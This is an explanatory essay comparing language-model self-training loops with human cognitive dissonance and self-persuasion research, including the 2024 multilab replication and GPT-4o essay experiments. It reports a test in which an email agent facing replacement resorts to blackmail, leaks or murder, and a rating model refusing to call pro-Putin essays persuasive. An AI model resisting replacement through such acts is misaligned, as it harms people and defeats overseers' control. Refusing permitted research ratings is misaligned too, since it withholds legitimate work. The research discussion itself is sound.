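# Self-perception, cognitive dissonance and self-persuasion as human analogues of AI self-training

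## What self-training is and why it is compared with human attitude change

Self-training means updating a language model on data that the model itself generated, selected or judged. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, give two reasons for the practice: expert human answers and ratings are expensive, and human ratings may stop being informative once a model matches its raters at a task. A side effect is that what a model writes or approves now helps shape it later.

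People's attitudes often change in a similar way, shifting to match what they have done, argued or said about themselves. An attitude is a person's favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something, which researchers usually measure on a rating scale. Psychologists have described several processes behind such shifts. In Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, holding inconsistent thoughts causes discomfort, which people reduce by changing one of the thoughts. In Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, people infer their own attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, as an observer would. In self-persuasion, people's attitudes change because of arguments they have generated themselves.

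Here, a model's "value" is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or conduct over others. Researchers infer it from the model's choices and statements, and the term implies nothing about whether the model has experiences. One reason to expect human psychology to be of some use is that models are trained on a large amount of human writing. Anthropic therefore expects its model Claude to reason with human concepts by default, which is why *Claude's Constitution*, the company's description of the character it wants Claude to have, uses words such as "virtue". This is a reason to look for parallels, but it does not show that the same mechanism is at work. The engineers who build self-training loops write mostly about cost and performance, so the comparison with attitude change is largely an inference drawn from two separate literatures.

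### One round of the loop

Suppose a model receives a prompt in which honesty and kindness conflict. A user's sister has spent six years on a novel and wants the user's opinion, but the user thinks it is bad. The model writes two answers. Answer A advises the user to tell her plainly and suggests wording. Answer B advises the user to praise her effort and keep the verdict private. The same model is then given both answers and a new instruction to score each for quality, and it scores A higher. This is a self-judgment because no person has said that candour is better here.

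The update comes next. Preference optimization makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely. One widely used version, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares the model under training with a reference copy of it and adjusts the weights so that this margin grows:

log [p_new(A) / p_ref(A)] − log [p_new(B) / p_ref(B)]

Here p(A) is the probability that a model assigns to answer A. A model that recommended candour in six of ten samples before the update might recommend it in seven of ten afterwards. The update may also change what it writes for other prompts, because the same weights produce all the model's output, including its advice about a colleague's speech and its scores for other answers. In the second round, the model uses the changed weights both to write new candidate answers and to judge them.

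Training directly makes the model produce more candid candidate answers. The standard it uses to judge them may or may not change, because the update trains the model on answers and not on verdicts. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical treatment, removes the distinction between writing answers and judging them. It defines the reward for an answer as the log-probability that the current model gives it, and uses that same model as the reference. Under this definition, answer A beats answer B exactly when the model was already more likely to write A than B.

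*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested how much a judge can pass on to a student model through scores alone. Small student models wrote lists of invented words or of numbers, and a judge scored the lists. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by a system prompt or by fine-tuning (further training on a chosen dataset). Kim and Choi then measured how far the student's preference moved towards the judge's animal, relative to a twin run whose judge preferred another animal. They found a shift in that direction in 17 of 48 experimental combinations, and it disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. The shifts were small, with a typical one changing the relative likelihood of the two animal names by about 7 per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on a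 different model family. In full self-training, the judge and the student are the same network, so they match as closely as possible.

### Four forms and where they came from

The simplest form of self-training is imitation. The model writes answers about the sister's novel, and fine-tuning on them makes it more likely to write similar answers again. Unfiltered, these answers contain candour and tact in roughly the proportions the model already produced, so the rule for selecting which answers to keep determines most of how training shifts the model's behaviour.

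Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced critique and revision against written principles in *Constitutional AI*. They took a model trained with human feedback to be helpful, but not to be harmless, and gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. After each answer, they asked the model to criticise it under one of 16 principles, picked at random, and then rewrite it. They repeated this four times per prompt, then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. The principles supply the values, but the model interprets them. In the novel example, it would draft answer B, read a principle about honesty, write that B leaves the sister misinformed, and produce something nearer to A.

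In a second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model picked the less harmful answer in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle. Those choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, were used to train a preference model, whose scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. This was only partly self-training, because the feedback model was separate from the assistant and did not change with it.

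Two findings bear on the human comparison. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals, and in the larger models skipping the critique made almost no difference to the scores. So a model's criticism of its own answer may not be what improves the answer. Bai and colleagues also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing, which produced verdicts with near-total confidence, and assistants trained on those verdicts gave more extreme responses. To correct this, the researchers limited the stated probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

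In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had one model both write answers and judge them. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For each new prompt, this model wrote four candidate answers and scored each out of five three times, and the researchers averaged the scores. The best and worst candidates formed a training pair for DPO. The updated model then repeated the procedure. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, an outside benchmark model, rose from 9.9 per cent before any self-judged training to 15.4 after one round and 20.4 after two.

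The judge's agreement with human rankings also rose, from 78.7 per cent to 80.4 and then 81.7, although the self-generated data contained no further examples of judging. The loop allows training on answers to affect judging, and here the effect was modest and welcome. The average length of the answers more than doubled over the same period, and Yuan and colleagues note that longer answers tend to get higher marks, so part of the measured gain in answer quality may reflect length. They tried two self-judged rounds in a single setting and did no safety evaluation.

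The remaining form does not change the weights. A model can rewrite its own system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. After reviewing its advice about the novel, it might add a line telling itself to be candid about creative work even when the truth is painful. Later answers would follow the line, but deleting it would bring the old behaviour back, because this is a context effect (a change in answers caused by earlier text). Yang and colleagues count improvement with fixed parameters as part of self-improvement, but the published loops mostly aim to improve task performance, not values. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), for instance, describes a loop that rewrites its own guidance for writing grading rubrics, and one run peaked at the fifth iteration. *Reward Engine* (2026) cautions, based on earlier work on language feedback, that simply prompting a model again can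 account for gains that researchers had credited to critique.

### Self-judgment in 2025 and 2026

Self-judgment has since become an ordinary part of training. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes its use for tasks that have no checkable answer, such as creative writing. The model compares its own outputs in pairs against a set of rubrics, and it may weigh most of those rubrics against its "internal priors", so its existing dispositions affect the reward by design. To keep the model's judgments accurate, Moonshot continually retrains it as a judge on tasks with answers that a program can verify. *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains a model to reason about sound, likewise adds the model's verdict on its own reasoning to a separate reward for getting the answer right. Other projects have applied self-judgment to medical questions and to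 single steps of mathematical reasoning, an area where earlier self-rewarding had done poorly. Answer keys are a good anchor for self-judgment in mathematics, but questions of value, such as the one about the sister's novel, have no answer key, so the anchoring there can only be indirect.

Anthropic now applies self-training directly to values. According to its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude writes conversations where the constitution is relevant, writes responses in line with the constitution's values, and ranks possible responses. Anthropic can use all of this to train future versions of Claude.

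The most complete published example is *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a short list of domains and threats and a "Model Spec", a document stating how the model should behave and why. The model wrote 7,137 matched pairs of dilemmas and the grading rubrics, then graded its own answers against the rubrics and the document. In the version with the best results on misaligned conduct, the model wrote 16 answers to each dilemma with the document in view, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best one without the document. This version therefore trained the model to imitate its own selected answers. Yuan and colleagues had found that training on good examples alone did not help. The results probably differ because the Model Spec led the model to include things in its answers that it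 would not have written unaided.

After one round, the model's rate of misaligned conduct fell from 79.1 to 3.8 per cent on Agentic Misalignment, a test in which an email agent faces replacement and can resort to blackmail, leaks or murder. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method amplifies the model's own reading of the document, so it could also strengthen flawed or narrow values in that reading.

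### Why the loop can change values that nobody chose to change

Shard theory offers a way to describe the risk. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, presents Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that human values are "shards", influences on decisions that past rewards have built up and that are active only in some contexts. When a friend's smile is rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke, and a friendship shard grows. The essay *Shard Theory* applies the same account to artificial networks and stresses that a learner's actions affect which rewards it meets later. Its example is a person who turns down a prestigious law school for fear of becoming more egotistical there, and whose present values thus steer away from experiences that would strengthen a rival one. A model that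 judges its own answers can influence its rewards much more directly. If a shard for candour is active while the model scores the two answers about the novel, that shard helps to pick the winner, and the update strengthens whatever produced the winner, quite possibly the same shard. The model would then be modifying its own values without planning to, and without the developer having chosen candour as a target. The essay does not discuss models that grade themselves, so this last step is an inference, and it rests on a theory that the essay itself says will probably not succeed.

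### Explicit, extreme and consistent

"Stronger values" could mean several things, and each needs its own measurement.

A value becomes more explicit when the model states it and the statement predicts how the model behaves. To test this, a researcher can ask the model how it ranks candour against tact, collect its advice on a hundred prompts like the one about the novel, and count how often the advice matches the stated ranking. The count means little unless it is compared with how well someone could have guessed the advice without hearing the statement.

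A value becomes more extreme when the trait is stronger or more frequent. If the trait is candour, its frequency is the share of sampled answers that recommend it. Measuring its strength requires a scale, such as outside raters' scores for bluntness from 1 to 5.

A value becomes more consistent when choices agree more often across situations and wordings. To measure this, the researcher rephrases the prompt, or replaces the novel with a painting or the sister with a colleague, and records how often two versions get the same recommendation.

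Any one of these changes can occur without the others. Suppose the advice scores 1 for bluntness under half of the wordings and 5 under the other half. If training brings every answer to 3, the average stays the same but the answers become fully consistent. If training instead makes the model harsher about novels but not about paintings, the trait becomes more extreme and less consistent. A model could also learn to report accurately that it spares relatives but not colleagues, without changing its advice, which would only make the value more explicit.

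Real results also differ depending on what is measured. The 3.8 per cent in *SIGMA* is for a model that reasons before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the trained model misbehaved in 38.4 per cent of cases, against 84.0 per cent for the untrained one. Training made good conduct much more frequent in both conditions, but the gap between them grew from about 5 to about 35 percentage points, so on this comparison the model became less consistent. The model also began to cite sections of the Model Spec in its reasoning, which looks like a value becoming explicit, though a citation meets the definition only if it predicts the choice that follows. In Kim and Choi's animal experiments, the likelihood of the judge's animal rose in several cases where the student still named the same animal as before when asked, so sampling answers alone would have shown no change.

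## How acting against an attitude can change it

A model that trains on its own answers changes because an algorithm adjusts its weights, but no such algorithm runs after a person speaks or acts. Psychologists therefore needed another explanation for why people's attitudes change to match their behavior. The American psychologist Leon Festinger gave the best-known one in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957), which researchers have since tested in hundreds of experiments. The largest, published in 2024, confirmed that arguing against one's own attitude shifts it a little. It did not confirm that people must feel free to refuse to make the argument for this to happen, a condition that most later versions of the theory treat as essential.

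### Festinger's theory

Festinger began with cognitions, meaning anything people know or believe about the world, themselves or their own conduct. Two cognitions can be irrelevant to each other, or they can be relevant and either consistent or inconsistent. In the textbook chapter *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues call two relevant cognitions inconsistent when the opposite of one follows from the other. "Follows" here refers to what a person would expect, not to strict logic.

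Suppose a woman who values honesty thinks her sister's novel is bad but tells her sister it is good. Her knowledge of what she said clashes with her opinion of the book and with her belief that she is honest, though it fits with her belief that the truth would have hurt. Festinger called such a clash dissonance. He held that its discomfort drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat, and that the pressure grows with the dissonance.

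Festinger also proposed how to gauge the amount of dissonance. It depends on the share of relevant cognitions that clash with the act, with each one weighted by its importance to the person:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

Here D is the total importance of the dissonant cognitions and C is the total importance of the consonant ones, which fit the act. If the woman's low opinion of the novel has an importance of 4, her belief in her honesty 5, and her wish to spare her sister 3, then D is 9, C is 3, and the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75.

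She can lower it in several ways. She could tell her sister the truth, which changes her conduct. She could decide that the novel is good after all. Her opinion then supports what she said, so D falls to 5, C rises to 7, and the ratio drops to 5/12, or 0.42. She could add a supporting thought, for example that encouragement keeps people writing. If that thought has an importance of 4, the ratio drops to 9/16, or 0.56. Or she could tell herself that honesty hardly matters in family conversations. If that cuts the importance of her honesty from 5 to 2, the ratio drops to 6/9, or 0.67.

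Festinger expected people to change whichever cognition is easiest to change. The woman cannot easily deny what she said, because her sister heard it, but she can more easily change her opinion of the novel, because nobody else knows it. For this reason, experimenters have mostly looked for attitude change as a sign of dissonance. The weights in the example are invented, and Festinger gave no procedure for measuring real ones. In practice, researchers can use the ratio to predict which of two situations should produce more dissonance, but not how far an attitude will move.

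### The $1 and $20 experiment

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the most famous test in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). They gave 71 male Stanford students deliberately tedious tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of spools, then another half-hour repeatedly giving each of 48 pegs a quarter turn.

The experimenter then told the students in two of the three groups that an assistant had failed to turn up, and offered them either $1 or $20 to stand in. The job was to tell the next participant, a woman in the waiting room, that the tasks were enjoyable. The control group received no such request. Afterwards an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked every student to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. Festinger and Carlsmith excluded 11 students from the paid groups, for reasons such as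 suspicion, refusal, or telling the woman the truth, which left 20 in each group.

| Group | Students | Mean enjoyment (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no lie | 20 | −0.45 |
| $1 for lying | 20 | +1.35 |
| $20 for lying | 20 | −0.05 |

The $1 group rated the tasks significantly higher than either of the other groups did. Festinger expected this because the ratio is higher when the payment is a weaker reason to lie. If the belief that the tasks were dull has an importance of 6 and $1 counts for 1 as a reason to lie, the ratio is 6/7, or 0.86. If $20 counts for 6, the ratio is 6/12, or 0.5. The students paid $1 therefore had more dissonance to reduce, and the easiest way was to decide that the tasks had been fairly interesting. Reinforcement theory, which dominated psychology at the time, predicted the reverse, because it held that larger rewards produce larger changes.

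The experiment has two weaknesses. First, Festinger and Carlsmith removed some students after assigning them to groups, including some who refused to lie, and people who refuse may be the ones whose attitudes are hardest to change. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) makes the same criticism of later experiments, some of which lost about a fifth of a group this way. Second, nobody measured discomfort. The ratings would look the same if Daryl Bem's rival explanation were right and the students had simply inferred their attitude from what they did and how little they were paid for it.

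### Choice, foreseeable harm and the self

Payments and orders both give people an outside reason for what they do. In 1967, Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones varied how much they paid students to write essays against their own views, and whether the students felt free to decline. A small payment changed attitudes more than a large one when students felt free to decline, but the large payment changed them more when students had no choice. Most researchers then varied the choice instead of the payment.

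This became the standard induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers lead people to act or argue against an attitude they hold and then measure that attitude. Typically, students write an essay supporting a policy they oppose. The experimenter reminds the high-choice group that they may refuse and simply tells the low-choice group to begin. Students in the low-choice group can attribute the essay to the instruction, so they should feel little pressure to change their minds.

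In *A New Look at Dissonance Theory* (1984), Cooper and Russell Fazio argued that acting against an attitude produces dissonance only if the act has an unwanted consequence and the person accepts responsibility for it. Accepting responsibility requires that the person chose the act freely and could have foreseen the consequence. The person then feels aroused, blames the arousal on the act, and changes the attitude to make the consequence seem less bad.

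Cooper and Stephen Worchel found evidence for the role of harm in a 1970 variation on the boring-task experiment. Poorly paid students came to like the task more only if their listener appeared to believe them. Mark Zanna and Cooper (1974) tested the role of arousal by giving students an inert pill. Those who wrote an essay by choice changed their attitudes much less if they believed the pill would make them tense, presumably because they blamed it for their tension. This is some of the best evidence that an unpleasant feeling contributes to the change, but each group had only ten people.

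Other researchers then challenged the idea that harm was necessary. Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues (1996) had people taste an unpleasant drink, write that they liked it, and throw the note away, so that the lie could not mislead anyone. Those who felt free to refuse still rated the drink more favourably than those who did not. Two further experiments in the same paper had ten or eleven people per group, according to *When Replication Fails*, a survey of this literature by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024). Buttlar and colleagues note that researchers later reconsidered most of the added conditions but still treated choice as central.

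Elliot Aronson, a former student of Festinger's, argued that the students who lied for $1 were troubled mainly by the clash between deceiving someone and thinking of themselves as decent people, rather than the clash between "it was dull" and "I said it was fun". On his account, a person without that self-image should feel little dissonance after the same lie. Claude Steele and Thomas Liu (1983) found that people changed their attitudes less if they had a chance to affirm a value that mattered to them. This fits the idea that dissonance comes from a threat to the self, but it also suggests that people can relieve the discomfort without resolving the inconsistency that caused it.

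The versions of dissonance theory differ in their predictions even for simple cases. Suppose a woman falsely praises her sister's novel, and the sister never believes her. Festinger's theory still predicts dissonance. Cooper and Fazio's predicts none, because the lie did no harm. Aronson's prediction depends on whether the woman sees herself as honest.

### The free-choice experiment

People may also change their preferences after choosing between things they like. Harmon-Jones, Nail and Boniecki, in *Inconsistency in Cognition*, call Jack Brehm's 1956 study of this effect the first controlled test of dissonance theory. Brehm asked 225 female students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio. He let most of them choose one of two products to keep and then asked them to rate everything again. Choosing creates dissonance because the rejected product's good points and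 the chosen product's bad points both clash with the decision.

The usual measure is the "spread", the rise in the rating of the chosen item plus the fall in the rating of the rejected one. Brehm found a spread of 0.85 points on an eight-point scale when the two products had similar initial ratings, which made the choice hard, and 0.37 when their initial ratings were far apart. Women who received a product as a gift, without choosing it, showed no such change.

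This experiment resembles a round of self-judgment more than the other classic dissonance experiments do. The resemblance is an inference and does not extend to the mechanism, because the model's update is designed to widen the gap between the two answers.

For half a century, psychologists took spread as evidence that choosing changes preferences. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that spread can appear even when no preference has changed. Their proof assumes only that ratings reflect people's preferences imperfectly and that the same preferences at least partly guide their choices. The choice then gives the researcher new information about what the person already liked.

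Suppose 100 people all rate two posters, A and B, at 5, but their ratings are noisy. Half of them actually like A at 6 and B at 4, and the other half the reverse. These preferences never change. Each person then chooses a poster. 80 per cent choose the one they truly prefer, and the rest choose the other through haste or a passing mood.

Then everyone rates both posters again, and the errors cancel out on average. Among the people who chose A, 80 per cent have a true rating of 6 for it and 20 per cent have a true rating of 4, so its average new rating is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6. The average for B in the same group is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 4.4. These averages are reversed among the people who chose B. The chosen poster has gone up by 0.6 and the rejected one down by 0.6, which leaves a gap of 1.2 between them, although nobody has changed their mind. The gap would disappear only if people chose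 at random.

The same error could arise in research on language models. A researcher might find two answers that a model scores equally, ask the model to choose one, and then have it score both again. If the scores are noisy, the chosen answer will tend to score higher the second time even if the model's weights haven't changed.

One corrected design adds a group that rates everything twice before choosing. Any spread in this group must come from the artefact, because the second rating precedes the choice. In the example, that spread would be 1.2. If people who chose after the first rating but before the second showed a spread of 1.5, only the remaining 0.3 would count as an effect of choosing. Chen and Risen ran such a group and found spread in it.

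Another solution is to use a choice that cannot reveal a preference. Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan (2010) told people they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names flashed by too quickly to read. The screen actually showed no destinations, and the researchers decided which one each person had supposedly picked. People still rated that destination more highly afterwards, but not when they believed a computer had made the choice.

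In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined the results of 43 studies that used corrected designs, with 2,191 participants in total. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (Cohen's d), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.49. Choosing therefore appears to change preferences, though the older studies cannot show by how much. The corrected designs remove the artefact but do not establish that discomfort causes the remaining change.

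### The 2024 replication

The evidence from the induced-compliance experiment came from small samples, though no comparable proof undermines it. To test it, David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and more than 100 other researchers adapted a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote essays about it. The original had ten people per group, and giving students a choice produced an effect of 2.40 standard deviations. Meta-analyses of similar experiments had found averages of 0.51 and 0.81. Vaidis and colleagues fixed their hypotheses, sample size and main analyses before collecting data, and planned for a 95 per cent chance of detecting effects as small as 0.20 to 0.25.

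Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students and worked in 14 languages. After exclusions, mostly of students who had guessed the study's purpose or would be leaving their university, 3,822 remained for the main comparison. One laboratory dropped out of the analysis because too many of its participants refused to write.

Nearly all the laboratories used a rise in tuition fees as the topic. Most asked students for their opinion of it at least a week beforehand, among questions on other subjects. In the laboratory, the students read that a university committee was considering the rise and already had enough arguments against it. Two groups then had up to five minutes to write arguments in favour, which the committee would supposedly use in its decision. The experimenter reminded the high-choice group that taking part was "completely up to you", asked whether they were willing,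 and had them sign a form. The experimenter just told the low-choice group to start. A third group, also with high choice, instead suggested other topics for future committees. All three groups then rated the fee rise from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

| Group | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Attitude beforehand (1–9) | Attitude afterwards (1–9) | Average change | Felt conflicted (1–5) |
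|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the rise, high choice | 6.50 | 1.60 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| For the rise, low choice | 4.44 | 1.66 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral topic, high choice | 6.91 | 1.62 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel freer, by 0.77 standard deviations, but did not change their attitudes any further. The high-choice and low-choice essay groups differed by −0.03 standard deviations in their final attitude (95 per cent interval −0.10 to 0.04) and by 0.02 in how much their attitude had changed (−0.07 to 0.11). The effect sizes reported in earlier meta-analyses lie far outside both ranges. Excluding students who had not followed the essay instructions did not change the pattern, nor did averaging four attitude questions instead of using one. Results did not differ significantly between laboratories.

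Arguing for the fee rise made students more favourable to it, though most remained firmly against it. The high-choice essay group ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable than the neutral group (0.18 to 0.34), and its attitudes had changed by 0.31 standard deviations more (0.22 to 0.41). On the nine-point scale, the essay added about half a point beyond the half-point rise also seen in the neutral group. Students began so close to the bottom of the scale that their second ratings had little room to move except up.

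The result for choice bears most directly on Cooper and Fazio's version, which makes responsibility a condition of dissonance. It is also a problem for Festinger's ratio, although he did not require free choice. An instruction to write is a reason for writing, so as a consonant cognition it should lower the dissonance, just as the $20 did. Festinger's version can still hold if the instruction was too mild to lower the dissonance much.

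The essay's effect fits the idea that inconsistency changes attitudes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says it tends to support the core of the theory. But the essay writers also spent several minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, which the neutral group did not, so they may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments. Vaidis and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. A comparison with self-training has to allow for the same ambiguity. The effect that replicated in people is an effect of producing arguments, and it did not depend on how free they felt while doing so.

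The students' reports of their feelings were meant to help decide between these explanations. Both groups that wrote for the fee rise felt more uncomfortable and more conflicted than the neutral group, as dissonance theory predicts. Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's account, which involves no discomfort. But within the high-choice essay group, students who reported more discomfort were less favourable to the rise, and discomfort did not statistically account for the essay's effect. Strong opponents may have found the essay more unpleasant and also been harder to persuade. Or, because the questions about feelings came after the attitude rating, a changed attitude might already have eased the discomfort. The data therefore support the claim that inconsistency causes discomfort more clearly than the claim that discomfort changes attitudes.

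### The dispute over choice

Several commentaries appeared alongside a reply by Sleegers and colleagues. In one, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones noted that the low-choice group rated its own freedom at 4.44 on a scale with a midpoint of 5. They argued that these students had felt moderately free, so they experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes for the same reason as the high-choice group. If so, the experiment had no proper low-choice group.

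Sleegers and colleagues accept that the rating was higher than usual. However, they gathered perceived-choice ratings from 61 earlier studies and found nine with even higher ratings in the low-choice group. In all nine, the researchers had interpreted their results as supporting dissonance theory. A moderate sense of freedom had evidently not prevented positive findings before, although the studies were small and some findings may have been false positives.

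Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data using how free each student reported feeling instead of the student's assigned group. Students who wrote for the fee rise moved towards it only if they reported high freedom. Pauer and colleagues conclude that the perception of choice matters, even though the laboratory's attempt to manipulate it did not affect attitudes. They suggest that consent forms and everyday experiences of nominal choice, such as accepting browser cookies, may have made the old procedure less effective.

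This is a correlation, and Sleegers and colleagues offer other explanations for it. Students with strong views might feel less free when writing against them and be less willing to change them. People who generally feel in control of their lives might also feel freer to revise their opinions. The reanalysis found the opposite relationship in the neutral group, which dissonance theory does not explain. Finally, students rated their freedom after they rated the fee rise, so those who had become more favourable to it may have remembered the essay as more voluntary.

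The random assignment provides a stronger test. The reminder raised perceived freedom by about two points, so if each extra point caused more attitude change, the high-choice group should have changed more, but it did not. The Harmon-Joneses can answer that choice only needs to pass a threshold, and that both groups had passed it. But that answer fits poorly with the reanalysis by Pauer and colleagues, who assume that attitude change rises steadily with perceived choice. Sleegers and colleagues point out that dissonance researchers have never agreed on which relationship to expect.

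The Harmon-Joneses also suggested that students might have blamed their discomfort on the COVID-19 pandemic or a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that an unrelated opening task had made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that misplaced blame should also have removed the effect of writing the essay, but that effect remained. They add that if a short task beforehand can prevent dissonance, then dissonance should hardly ever occur in daily life, where people are nearly always doing something else first. A preprint, *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?*, objects that the researchers mention no pilot study. They did pretest 15 possible essay topics, but this would not have shown whether the low-choice instruction was strong enough.

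In their reply, Sleegers and colleagues also examined 104 earlier essay experiments that manipulated choice, and found an average of about 17 people per group. An experiment would need 86 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a typical effect in social psychology, which they put at 0.43 standard deviations. The largest of the earlier experiments had 70 per group, and none had been preregistered. If the true effects were of ordinary size, most of these experiments should have failed to detect them, so the long record of successes suggests that many failures went unpublished. Sleegers and colleagues do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, but they argue that if it holds only under special conditions, its defenders need to state those conditions in advance. Otherwise, defenders can explain any missing attitude change by saying that participants reduced dissonance in some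 other way, such as by deciding that the issue was trivial.

The Harmon-Joneses returned to the dispute in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post republished by QOSHE. They question the choice to replicate a 1983 paper in which only one of two experiments had shown the predicted attitude change. The criticism is reasonable, but in making it they also concede that a standard example of the effect was unreliable from the start. As further support, they cite *Reply to Cummins et al* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the language model GPT-4o shifts its attitude more after writing an essay it has ostensibly chosen to write. They argue that the model must have acquired this tendency from people.

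A better test of choice would need a low-choice group whose members clearly felt they had little choice, and enough people to detect a small effect. It would also need a group that read or wrote the same arguments without acting against its own attitude, to separate the effect of inconsistency from that of persuasion. Until someone runs such a test, the free-choice experiments with corrected designs offer firmer evidence that people's own decisions change their preferences. Buttlar and colleagues also recommend experiments on hypocrisy, which don't rely on comparing high and low choice. In these experiments, people publicly recommend a standard and then recall their own failures to meet it.

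## Whether language models shift towards what they have just written

After GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, writes an essay for or against a politician, its rating of that politician moves towards the essay's position, and by more than students' attitudes did in the 2024 replication. Researchers disagree about why. The model might be responding to having written the essay, to having supposedly chosen it, or simply to having the essay earlier in the conversation.

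### Essays about Vladimir Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o an induced-compliance task. The team included Eddie Harmon-Jones, who has criticised the 2024 replication. Their first experiment had 150 conversations, 50 in each of three groups. The model wrote roughly 600 words for Putin in one group, against him in another, and on the normal distribution in the control group. The researchers then told the model that the next task was unrelated and that it should not base its answers on the previous one. They asked it to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so no rating could influence another.

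Lehr and colleagues combined the four ratings into one score, where 0 is the average across all conversations and each unit is one standard deviation. The mean score was +1.04 after favourable essays, 0.00 after control essays and −1.03 after hostile ones.

The second experiment had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six groups, and varied whether the model was given a choice of essay. In the choice groups, the researchers told the model that it could "freely choose which type of essay to write", but added that they already had a few essays on one side and needed more on the other. In the no-choice groups, they told it that it "must" write a particular essay. The no-choice prompt for favourable essays ended with "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin."

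| Essay | Mean score, no choice | Effect relative to control (d) | Mean score, choice | Effect relative to control (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | 2.01 | +1.24 | 2.75 |
| Control | −0.10 | – | +0.01 | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | 1.37 | −1.08 | 1.83 |

Choice enlarged the shifts after both favourable and hostile essays by about a third. Compared with the control group, a favourable essay raised the score by 0.95 without choice and 1.24 with it, and a hostile essay lowered it by 0.81 without choice and 1.09 with it. The raw scores make choice seem to matter much more for favourable essays because the control score also rose by about 0.1 in the choice condition. Choice raised the raw score after favourable essays by 0.39 and lowered it after hostile essays by only 0.17, and the latter difference was not significant when the researchers used only the model's numerical answers.

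*Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, a Harvard news article about the research, gives some of the differences in points on the original scale. After choosing to write a favourable essay about Putin, GPT-4o rated his leadership 1.5 points higher and his effect on Russia two points higher than after choosing to write a hostile one. The team also found the effect with essays about President Xi Jinping of China and President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi of Egypt.

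It is misleading of Lehr and colleagues to call their effects enormous by human standards. Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread of the answers, and repeated answers from one model vary much less than answers from different people. In an early pilot, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership at 5.24 after writing an assigned favourable essay and 3.98 after a control essay, a difference of 1.26 points on a seven-point scale and a d of 2.65. Among the students in the 2024 replication, the difference was 0.46 points on a nine-point scale, with a d of 0.26. The model's effect is ten times as large in standard deviations, but less than four times as large as a share of the scale.

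The pilot also raises doubt about whether this was really an induced-compliance task. A rating of 4 meant "neither good nor bad", so GPT-4o started almost exactly neutral on Putin's leadership. Neither essay contradicted a firm attitude, whereas the students had argued for a fee rise they strongly opposed.

### Whether better essays explain the effect of choice

If GPT-4o wrote more persuasive essays when it had a choice, the essays alone could explain the larger shift. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin. They had planned to ask how persuasive each essay was, but Claude consistently refused to call favourable essays persuasive, so they asked how satisfying the argument would be to a reader who already agreed with it. Claude also rated each essay's clarity, its positivity towards Putin, and how good a leader its author seemed to think he was.

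The essays differed slightly between the choice and no-choice groups. Choice widened the gap between the favourable and hostile groups by 0.56 standard deviations before adjustment for the four ratings and by 0.53 after, so essay quality, as Claude measured it, explains very little of the choice effect. But the ratings were crude. Average clarity was between 6.87 and 6.97 out of 7 in every group, which left almost no variation in clarity to adjust for, and none of the ratings recorded which arguments an essay used.

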